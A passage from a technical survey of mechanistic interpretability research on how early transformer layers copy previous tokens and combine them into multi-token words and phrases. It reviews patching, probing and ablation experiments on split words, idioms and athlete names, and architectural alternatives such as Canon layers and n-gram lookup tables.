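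Any nonlinear function will give a ratio above zero, so the team repeated the test with the MLPs' weights shuffled. The ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Training evidently made these layers combine the two names more than a random network would. In the residual stream, where the MLP outputs are added to the original sum, the ratio was about 0.3 after layer 2 and 0.5 after layer 6.

Still, the early layers do more than hash names. The athlete's sport gradually becomes more readable across the layers where the hashing supposedly happens. Even in MLP 1, outputs have a larger norm for known names than for unknown combinations, whereas a pure hash would not distinguish between them.

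One neuron in layer 5 also has an obvious role. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.893, and replacing its output with the average raises the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its input amplifies evidence of baseball that earlier layers have already written. With that part removed, the AUROC was still 0.83. Outside the athlete prompts, the neuron also fires on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so it isn't purely a baseball neuron.

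### Rebuilding a split word

An athlete's sport is a coarse measure of whether a model has recognised the name, because hundreds of athletes share each sport. Busigin and Pinter use a finer measure, *canonicity*, in their split-word study of Llama 2-7B. It is the cosine similarity, at layer 30 of 32, between the residual stream at the second piece of a split word and the residual stream at the intact word.

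Canonicity is measured at a late layer so that the computation will have settled, but not at the last layer, which reshapes the vector for next-token prediction. It tracks behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matches its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" leads to much the same continuations as the intact word, such as "technology", but splitting it into "advance" and "d" leads to "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet".

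The experiments compare a successful split with a failed one that shares one of its pieces:

- The *first piece differs* in "po" + "or", which succeeds with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err" + "or", which fails with 0.48. There are 6,409 pairs of this kind.
- The *second piece differs* in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51).

In the first kind, the second position starts out identical in both runs, so any difference there must come through attention. In the second kind, the heads can copy from the same first piece in both runs.

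Busigin and Pinter patched one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one, at the second piece, and measured the share of the gap that each patch closed:

$$\frac{\text{patched similarity} - \text{failed run's similarity}}{\text{successful run's similarity} - \text{failed run's similarity}},$$

where each similarity is to the intact word from the successful run, "poor" in the first example.

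### What attention delivers and what the MLP adds

When the first piece differs, patching the attention output of layer 1 closes 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. The average similarity rises from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for successful runs without patching. Agreement with the intact word's top next token rises from 3.5% to 27.6%. A patch from an unrelated word only brings agreement to 3.9%, so the improvement doesn't come simply from disturbing the failed run. The most effective single MLP in this setting, at layer 2, closes 28% of the gap.

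When the second piece differs, the same attention patch closes 1% of the gap, and patching the layer 1 MLP output closes 53%.

Three of the layer's heads do most of the copying. When the first piece differs, head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%. All three at once close 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate effects. A nonlinear MLP that responds only when enough of the signal arrives would produce an excess like this, but cosine similarity is also nonlinear and could account for some of it.

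Head 27 is a very clear case of plain copying in a trained model. Its outputs at two second pieces that follow the same first piece, such as "lder" and "od", have an average cosine similarity of 0.998, compared with 0.144 when the first pieces differ. High cosine similarity alone wouldn't rule out pair-dependent attention, which changes only the length of the copied vector. The failure of the attention patch when the second piece differs does rule that out, because the patch would also have transferred any difference in length.

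The outputs of these heads are only slightly aligned with the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so the heads do not write the finished word themselves. The strength of this alignment has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the success of the split. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge that the MLP uses to assemble the word.

The evidence about the MLP is less clear. Because "lder" and "od" are different tokens, the MLP's output would differ between the two runs even if it ignored the first piece. Part of the 53% could therefore be information about "lder" alone. Patching in the MLP output from "ho" + "lder", which keeps the second piece but changes the word, would help separate that from information about the whole word. The control with unrelated words, which closes 12% of the gap, can't separate them because it changes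 both pieces.

Ablation gives some independent support. Zeroing the layer 1 MLP at the second piece lowers the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, and zeroing the layer 0 MLP lowers it by a similar amount. Removing any single MLP after layer 3 has almost no effect. Since 0.78 is still above the average of 0.65 in the lowest fifth of splits, the layer 1 MLP can't be the only component responsible.

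Busigin and Pinter also multiplied that MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose up to the normal strength and then declined, with no sudden step, and they conclude that the MLP doesn't retrieve words as discrete entries. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment. The scaling happens after the neurons have responded, so the curve could be smooth even if each neuron behaved like a switch.

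### Words in more than two pieces

Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six pieces and compared pairs like "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only at the start.

Patching the whole residual stream at the last piece of a word first closed 80% of the gap at layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 5 for three-piece words. Six-piece words needed only one more layer, layer 6. The distance between the differing piece and the last piece seems to matter more than the word's length, since the threshold came at layer 3 for three-piece words that differ in the middle piece.

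The middle pieces of a word pass along information about the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the residual stream at the middle pieces with the stream from the failed run. Those positions hold the same tokens in both runs, so the swap could lower canonicity only if the stream there carried information about the first piece. Canonicity at the end of the word fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and up to 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and these layers came about one layer later for each position further right, as expected if the information moves in a chain of short hops.

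The chain can't be the only route, because most of the canonicity remained when all the middle positions carried the wrong information. The relays also compensate for one another. In five-piece words, corrupting them together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### Twelve models compared

Busigin and Pinter repeated the two-piece experiments on twelve models. In every model, attention first reads the earlier piece, then MLPs in the same or slightly later layers perform word-specific computation. The number of layers involved varies widely. The table shows the results of patching the whole residual stream at the last piece when the first piece differs.

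| Model | Positional encoding | Gap closed after layer 1 | First layer with 80% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 82.8% | 1 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 74.0% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 62.2% | 3 |
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 60.5% | 2 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 59.9% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 51.9% | 2 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 25.8% | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned | 15.7% | 10 |
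| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 4.0% | 5 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 2.3% | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 2.3% | 7 |

Rotary models finish earlier than models with learned position vectors. Positional encoding is the only property Busigin and Pinter list that separates the two groups, which overlap in size, depth, tokenizer and training data. BLOOM behaves like the rotary models on two-piece words, but on four-piece words it needs 17 layers to reach 80%, as many as GPT-2 XL.

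Their explanation is that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token sharply in layer 1, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which token is the previous one. They haven't tested this, but it fits GPT-2 small, where the sharpest previous-token heads appear only in layers 2 to 4. It fits less well with the idea that GPT-2's layer 0 is the main site of detokenization. In larger GPT-2 models, only 2.3% of the gap has closed after two full layers. If GPT-2 small resembles them, the affinities that Kamoda and colleagues found in layer 0 may be real but contribute little to the finished word.

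### A probe for successful reconstruction

If the early layers determine whether a split word will be rebuilt, the outcome should be detectable in those layers. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity, averaged the residual vectors within the top fifth and within the bottom fifth, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

At layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, a probe separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. With shuffled labels, performance fell to chance. Across the twelve models, each probed at the depth where patching closed 80% of the gap, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in context.

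The probe's good scores don't answer the question about phrases. It uses a single direction for "this split will work", which is the same for "folder" and "poor", so it can't identify which word the pieces form. Dropping the middle three fifths also makes the task easier than predicting whether an arbitrary split will work. The test kept all splits of one word together, but different words can share a second piece, so the probe may have partly learned that some pieces make good endings and others, such as a lone "d", make bad ones.

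### How far the two studies agree

| | Athletes' names | Split words |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Google DeepMind | Busigin and Pinter |
| Main model | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2-7B |
| Attention that brings in the earlier token | layers 0 and 1 | mostly layer 1 |
| MLPs that matter most | layers 2 to 6 | layers 0 to 3 |
| Measure of success | the right one of three sports | similarity to the intact word |

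Both studies support copying followed by combination in an MLP. The athlete study makes the stronger case because it replaced the early layers with something that can't represent a pair, and the later MLPs still found the sport. The split-word study has stronger evidence for the copying itself, which it traces to particular heads and the values they carry. Because it patched activations rather than separate paths, its 53% for attention includes whatever later MLPs did with the copied piece.

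The athlete study may have found a longer run of MLPs simply because its task is harder. Recalling an athlete's sport requires a fact about the person, which is a step beyond rebuilding a word like "folder". The two studies also used different models, and nobody has run both tasks on the same one.

The split-word study gives evidence against a strong claim for the first layer. In Llama 2, the decisive attention is in the second layer (layer 1), and patching any component of layer 0 has no effect when the first piece differs. Copying in layer 0 therefore isn't what determines the word, although layer 0 heads may still write something that becomes useful only after layer 1 has added its own copy. One possible reason layer 1 matters more is that its heads can copy a token after the first MLP has processed it, as they do in Pythia, where the lookup also needs layer 1 attention.

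Busigin and Pinter also ran a control with ordinary words. They built 1,000 two-word sequences and paired them so that the second word was the same, as in "the cat" and "a cat". An intact word like "cat" has no separate whole-word version to compare it with, so they scored this experiment by similarity to the source run's own layer 30 vector. By that measure, the layer 1 attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words, about eight times as much.

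So the early copy seems to matter a great deal when the pieces make no sense apart and very little when the second word can stand alone. "Social security", two words with a joint meaning, falls somewhere in between. The control doesn't show which case it is closer to, but running the same patch on a list of compound nouns would be an easy way to find out.

Busigin and Pinter state two further limits. Canonicity compares the model's vector for a split word with its vector for the intact word, so a split word might count as a failure even if its vector works perfectly well downstream. Their method also needs a single-token version of every word, which excludes the names, technical terms and rare words that models have to assemble from pieces. Whether the same mechanism handles those is an open question. In the athlete study, the simplification to a sum covers only two-token names, and the team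 didn't pursue longer ones.

### Tests of single heads on natural phrases

No published experiment appears to have ablated or patched individual early heads and then tested whether the model still distinguishes a natural two-word phrase from its half-matches. Three studies from 2025 come fairly close to this test.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked at ambiguous nouns after a modifier, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared a model's vectors for "lamb" in different sentences with people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In Pythia 14M, the smallest Pythia model, two heads in layer 2 attended strongly to the modifier. One of them, which gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76, is close to an ordinary previous-token head, because in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mainly to "of", while the other head still attended to "friendly".

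Zeroing the query and key weights of these heads reduced the R² of the model's fit to the human ratings by about 0.03 more than zeroing those of other heads in the layer. This is a substantial reduction because the intact model's R² is only 0.15. In Pythia 410M, Rivière and Trott tested six heads, three of them in layer 0. The extra reduction averaged 0.001, against an intact R² of 0.52, and disappeared by the last layers. The larger model probably has other heads that can perform the same function.

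The measure also can't distinguish copying from combination. If a head copies some information about "marinated" into the vector at "lamb", that vector moves away from the one at "lamb" in "friendly lamb", even if the model never combines the two words into a single feature.

Idioms provide a sharper contrast between a phrase and its parts. Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.2 1B on 245 idioms in sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They calculated the total probability of next words that suited the figurative meaning, such as "old", and the total for words that suited the literal one, such as "angry". Averaging out the attention outputs of layer 1 at the idiom's tokens lowered the figurative total by 0.30 and raised the literal one by 0.16, the largest shift for any layer. The MLPs of layers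 0 to 2 had effects in the same direction.

Oh and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and identified 20 that favour the figurative reading. They then transferred the outputs of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom into a literal paraphrase. This raised the figurative total by 0.17, while transferring random components had almost no effect. Because they transferred the heads and MLPs together, the result doesn't show what the heads contribute alone.

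The only natural bigram in these experiments is "rocket science", one of eight idioms that *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied in Gemma 2 2B. Gomes compared the vectors at the end of "It's not rocket science" and "It's not difficult", and used path patching to find the heads that make them similar. The patching used replacement words close in meaning to the originals, such as "missile" for "rocket" and "physics" for "science". Patching two heads in layer 1 had the largest effects, reducing the similarity by 0.03 and 0.02. No head in layer 0 had an effect above 0.01.

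Longer idioms gave larger effects. Head 0 of layer 2 accounted for 0.20 in "kicked the bucket", where two layer 0 heads also contributed 0.07 and 0.09. Across the eight idioms, most of the exchange between tokens happened in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. That order suggests that the model copies first and combines later, but Gomes deliberately left the MLPs unpatched, so he didn't test the combination step.

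Gomes did find attention that depends strongly on the pair of words. For head 0 of layer 2, the match between query and key is 72 for "bucket" and "kicked" and 81 for "sack" and "hit". For the crossed pairs, it is 50 for "bucket" and "hit" and only 14 for "sack" and "kicked". The interaction contrast of these scores is 72 − 50 − 14 + 81 = 89, far from zero. By layer 2, however, two MLPs have already acted on both words. In several cases, Gomes found that changing an idiom's earlier tokens altered the query at its last token, so this head may be responding to a combination that an earlier layer had begun to build.

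## Evidence from models trained for the purpose

In the idiom and split-word experiments, researchers did not control the training data, so they could not control why a model might need the earlier token. Researchers who train their own models can choose a task that requires copying, or change the architecture so that each position receives information about neighbouring tokens without using attention.

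### Finding paths in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a random 16-node tree as pairs of tokens, source node first. Each node has different tokens as a source and as a target. The prompt then gives a goal and the root, and the model has to produce the path between them. The model had 1.2 million parameters and solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

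At each target token, the layer 0 head attends by position to the source token just before it and copies that source token. After the goal appears, the same head attends to the goal instead.

To check for this copying, Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the whole edge from the vector at one of its two tokens. They used 8,000 examples for training and another 8,000 for testing, and compared the vectors before and after layer 0. They also trained a similar probe to predict the goal from the vectors at the path tokens.

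| Vector at | Probe predicts | F1 before layer 0 | F1 after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| target token | the edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| source token | the edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| path token | the goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The source token can't attend to its target, because the target comes later. Each node is the target of only one edge, so the earlier edges rule out the targets they list, which may explain the source token's small improvement.

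### Why a perfect score is not enough

A plain sum of the two tokens would also let a probe score 1.00. The probe can score each of the 16 × 15 = 240 possible edges separately. If the two tokens occupy separate directions, the correct edge always scores highest because only it matches both tokens, even though nothing in the vector is specific to the pair.

An additive probe fails on crossed pairs only when it has to put them into one class. A stricter probe would have a single output that is high for the edges 3→7 and 5→9 but low for 3→9 and 5→7. Random trees contain many examples of all four edges, so this test would be much easier here than in natural text, where "Los Diego" hardly ever occurs. Even if the probe succeeded, it wouldn't show that attention alone was responsible, because the vectors after layer 0 also include the output of the first MLP.

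A joint feature would be of little use in this task anyway. To move one step up the tree, a later head finds the edge whose target is the current node and copies that edge's source, so it uses the two tokens separately. A feature for the whole edge would be less convenient, since the head has to find the edge by its target alone.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing each head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that step. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Copying in layer 0 therefore supports a working algorithm, but the evidence is equally consistent with two separately readable pieces of information and with a single combined feature.

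### When previous-token heads appear

Language models acquire previous-token heads early in training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu ran the models on sequences of random tokens, calculated the ratio between each head's attention to the previous token and its average attention to other tokens, and recorded when at least 30 heads reached a ratio of 30.

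| Model | 30 previous-token heads | 3 induction heads | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 117 billion | 23 billion | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | 5,117 billion |

These are upper limits on when the heads formed, because the preceding Pythia checkpoint that Xu sampled is at 1.1 billion tokens and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion. An induction circuit can work with far fewer than 30 previous-token heads, so the late figure for OLMo doesn't mean that induction came before any previous-token head.

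The criterion is also loose. With 200 tokens visible, a head reaches a ratio of 30 by giving the previous token only about 13% of its attention, so the count probably includes many local-context heads.

Xu found no heads in layers 0 and 1 that nearly always attended to the first token of the text when given random tokens, at any checkpoint of any of the three models. This counts against the idea that some heads in these layers attend to the previous token in known phrases and to the first token otherwise. A head could still attend to the previous token only in known phrases if it had another default, such as the current token.

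Xu calls the absence of these heads an architectural property. The case for that is weaker, because every layer starts training without them and layers 2 and 3 of Pythia 1B never develop any either.

### Why they form

Training a small model to continue repeated sequences is enough to produce a previous-token head. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on random text with the letter statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same output character, which was chosen anew for each sequence. To predict the output, a model has to find an earlier copy of the trigger and repeat the character that followed it. Two-layer models reached over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

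Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model so that they could follow each matrix. They kept the embeddings and most of the value matrices at their random starting values. In this model, a perfect previous-token head has the attention matrix

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t^{\top} p_{t-1},$$

which gives a high score when the query is at position $t$ and the key is at $t-1$. The head never learned its OV circuit. A random matrix was good enough, because in a high-dimensional space it sends the copied token to a direction nearly perpendicular to every existing embedding. Separating "the previous token is *social*" from "the current token is *social*" may therefore require very little training.

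The previous-token head was the last part of the circuit to form. At first, attention was almost uniform, but the correct output appeared in the text, so the output matrix could learn to repeat characters it received. The layer 1 head then learned which positions to attend to, which gave the layer 0 head a training signal to copy the previous token. When Bietti and colleagues froze parts of the model for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The layer 0 head also learned early positions faster than late ones, probably because each trigger's first occurrence tends to come early.

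Ordinary bigram predictions can delay the process. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a two-layer model without MLPs in which training changed mainly four quantities. Three of them build the induction circuit, and one of these is the strength of attention to the previous token. The fourth is a memorised table of which token usually follows another. The model learns this table first, and the training signal for the other three then shrinks by the factor

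$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v,$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose usual successor is wrong in this text. If both are 0.1, the signal falls to 0.19 of its original strength. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long text instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong.

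The circuit's location can also depend on the random starting weights, which determined whether the previous-token head in a three-layer version formed in layer 0 or layer 1. That could explain differences between training runs, but not the consistent gap between rotary models and those with learned position vectors.

These experiments can't show how much phrases contribute to the formation of previous-token heads, because neither simplified model had a nonlinear MLP. Copying could help through induction but not by providing input to a phrase neuron. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that a linear layer like theirs can't give a pair of tokens its own vector.

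### Matching two tokens without a pair feature

A model can use two-token contexts without representing any pair of tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) trained small models in which one layer 0 head copies the previous token and another copies the token two back. The trained heads behaved almost exactly like hand-built ones. In the hand-built version, the next layer has only two trainable numbers, one for each distance.

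Suppose an earlier position scores 4 for each of its two copied tokens that matches the current context. A full match scores 8, a half-match 4 and no match 0. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so a full match gets $e^4 \approx 55$ times the weight of a half-match. This turns a plain sum of two matches into something close to an AND, so behaviour that depends on a two-word context is weak evidence for a two-word feature.

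*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in a small model trained on language, with two previous-token heads in layer 0 and two induction heads in layer 1.

### Keys that already contain the previous token

Another way to study the copying is to make it unnecessary. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) introduced "smeared keys", which mix each position's key with the key of the position before it:

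$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns the number α, and the logistic function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. Suppose "Barack Obama" appears in a text and "Barack" comes up again later. The smeared key at "Obama" includes part of the key for "Barack", so a single head at the second "Barack" can attend to "Obama" and copy it. An ordinary model needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to do this.

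These one-layer and two-layer models were otherwise identical to the study's ordinary small models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the change allowed the induction circuit to form within a single layer. This is good evidence that delivering the previous token is a bottleneck for induction.

The smeared-key experiment provides almost no evidence about phrase features, because smearing changes the keys but not the values or the residual stream. Smeared keys make it easier for a later "Barack" to attend to "Obama", but the vector at "Obama" may still contain no readable record of the word before it.

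### Short convolutions

Canon layers put the neighbours' vectors directly into the computation. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, defines them by

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

The sum covers the current token and the three before it. Each $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The layers can go in four places: before attention; on attention's queries, keys and values; before the MLP; or inside the MLP, just before its nonlinear function. The full version uses all four in every layer of the model.

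A Canon layer resembles a set of previous-token heads with fixed attention. When placed directly after the embeddings, it produces a plain sum with an interaction contrast of exactly zero, so a later component must produce anything specific to a token pair.

The weights need to differ between coordinates. Allen-Zhu reports that even fixed random weights help considerably, whereas multiplying each neighbour by a single number, such as 0.4, can make the model worse. This is probably because a single number, unlike random weights, doesn't change the direction of the copied token's vector.

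On a simple recall task with 500 tokens, a one-layer rotary transformer needed vectors of at least 128 dimensions. When Canon layers were added, it reached 100% accuracy with only 16 dimensions. A two-layer model without Canon layers also reached 100% with 16.

The gains were also large on harder artificial tasks. In one, the model must follow a chain of links through a shuffled list without writing down intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu compared rotary transformers with and without Canon layers, trained on the same data. Without Canon layers, accuracy was close to zero at four steps, while with them it exceeded 50% at eight.

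A variant of this task more closely resembles the problem of words split across tokens. Each node's name is five to seven tokens long and uses an alphabet of only four tokens, so a single token reveals little. The ordinary model failed completely, but the Canon model was highly accurate even at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu concludes that the layers enrich the representation of multi-token segments, since a link is 10 to 14 tokens long and a Canon layer reaches back only three. However, four such layers in one block can pass information up to 12 tokens back. The result is consistent with better detokenization, but direct transfer along the link could also contribute.

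### Gains in larger models

Short convolutions also help language models of ordinary size. In a follow-up, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained eight pairs of Llama-style models from scratch. One model in each pair had Canon layers and the other didn't, and both saw the same data in the same order. The table shows their scores after a trillion training tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving.

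| Parameters | Ordinary model | With Canon layers | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | about 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | about 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | about 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score. The layers add at most 0.15% to the number of parameters, so extra capacity can't explain much of the gain. But the Canon models also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison measures both changes together.

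Much larger models have since adopted related designs. Allen-Zhu mentions Inkling (975 billion parameters), which applies short convolutions to keys and values, and Marin (535 billion), which applies them to keys, a design similar to smeared keys.

Allen-Zhu also added Canon layers to three kinds of model that replace attention with a running memory. Averaged over the three sizes, the gain on 13 benchmarks was 1.5 points for GLA5 (which has the simplest memory), 0.7 for GDN2 and 0.4 for Mamba2. He suggests that models with more elaborate memories gain less because they already mix neighbouring tokens. This is plausible, but he infers how much they already mix tokens largely from the gains that the mixing is supposed to explain.

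### Does this free early attention?

If supplying neighbouring tokens directly improves a model this much, ordinary transformers probably use some attention, depth or training time to fetch them. Results for models without positional encoding support this. These models have trouble singling out the previous token, and Allen-Zhu found that adding Canon layers often made them perform as well as rotary models. Much of the benefit of rotary encoding may therefore come from helping heads find nearby tokens.

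The claim that Canon layers free the heads of layer 0 is less well supported. The full version adds Canon layers throughout the model, where they carry vectors that many earlier components have already processed. Much of the benefit could therefore come from later layers or from mixing neighbours repeatedly.

The large gains in reasoning depth also haven't clearly carried over to natural text. Allen-Zhu tested whether models could combine two stated facts about birth years to choose among three possible answers. No model reliably beat chance, though the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no background text.

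Accuracy scores can't show whether any heads changed, or which ones. A Canon model could keep all its previous-token heads and use the convolution as a second source of information about neighbouring tokens. The 16 Llama-style models are public, so researchers can measure the previous-token score of every layer 0 head in each matched pair. Lower scores in the Canon models would show that those heads had been doing the same job as the convolution. An interaction contrast before and after the first MLP would then show whether the neighbours' vectors become a phrase feature, which the benchmark results don't show.

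### Lookup tables for whole n-grams

A lookup table can supply a finished phrase vector instead of its ingredients. DeepSeek's Engram (2026) belongs to this family. In the simplest form, for a previous token A and a current token B, the model adds a learned vector for the pair:

$$x_t = e_B + E[h(A,B)],$$

where $E$ is the table and $h$ determines which row belongs to the pair. Giving every pair in GPT-2's vocabulary its own row would take 2.5 billion rows, or almost two trillion numbers at GPT-2 small's width. Practical tables therefore let many pairs share a row.

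The interaction contrast of the added vectors is

$$E[h(A,B)] - E[h(A',B)] - E[h(A,B')] + E[h(A',B')],$$

which is generally not zero when the four pairs use different rows. "Social security" then has its own direction before any head or MLP has run, even if the table is random. A successful probe on such a model would only confirm that the table works.

Comparing a lookup table with a convolution would be more informative, because both deliver the previous token but only the table combines it with the current one. If the table helped much more, combining the tokens would appear hard for ordinary models. Similar gains would suggest that the main difficulty is fetching the previous token. The models would need equal numbers of parameters, because a large table can also improve predictions by storing more facts.
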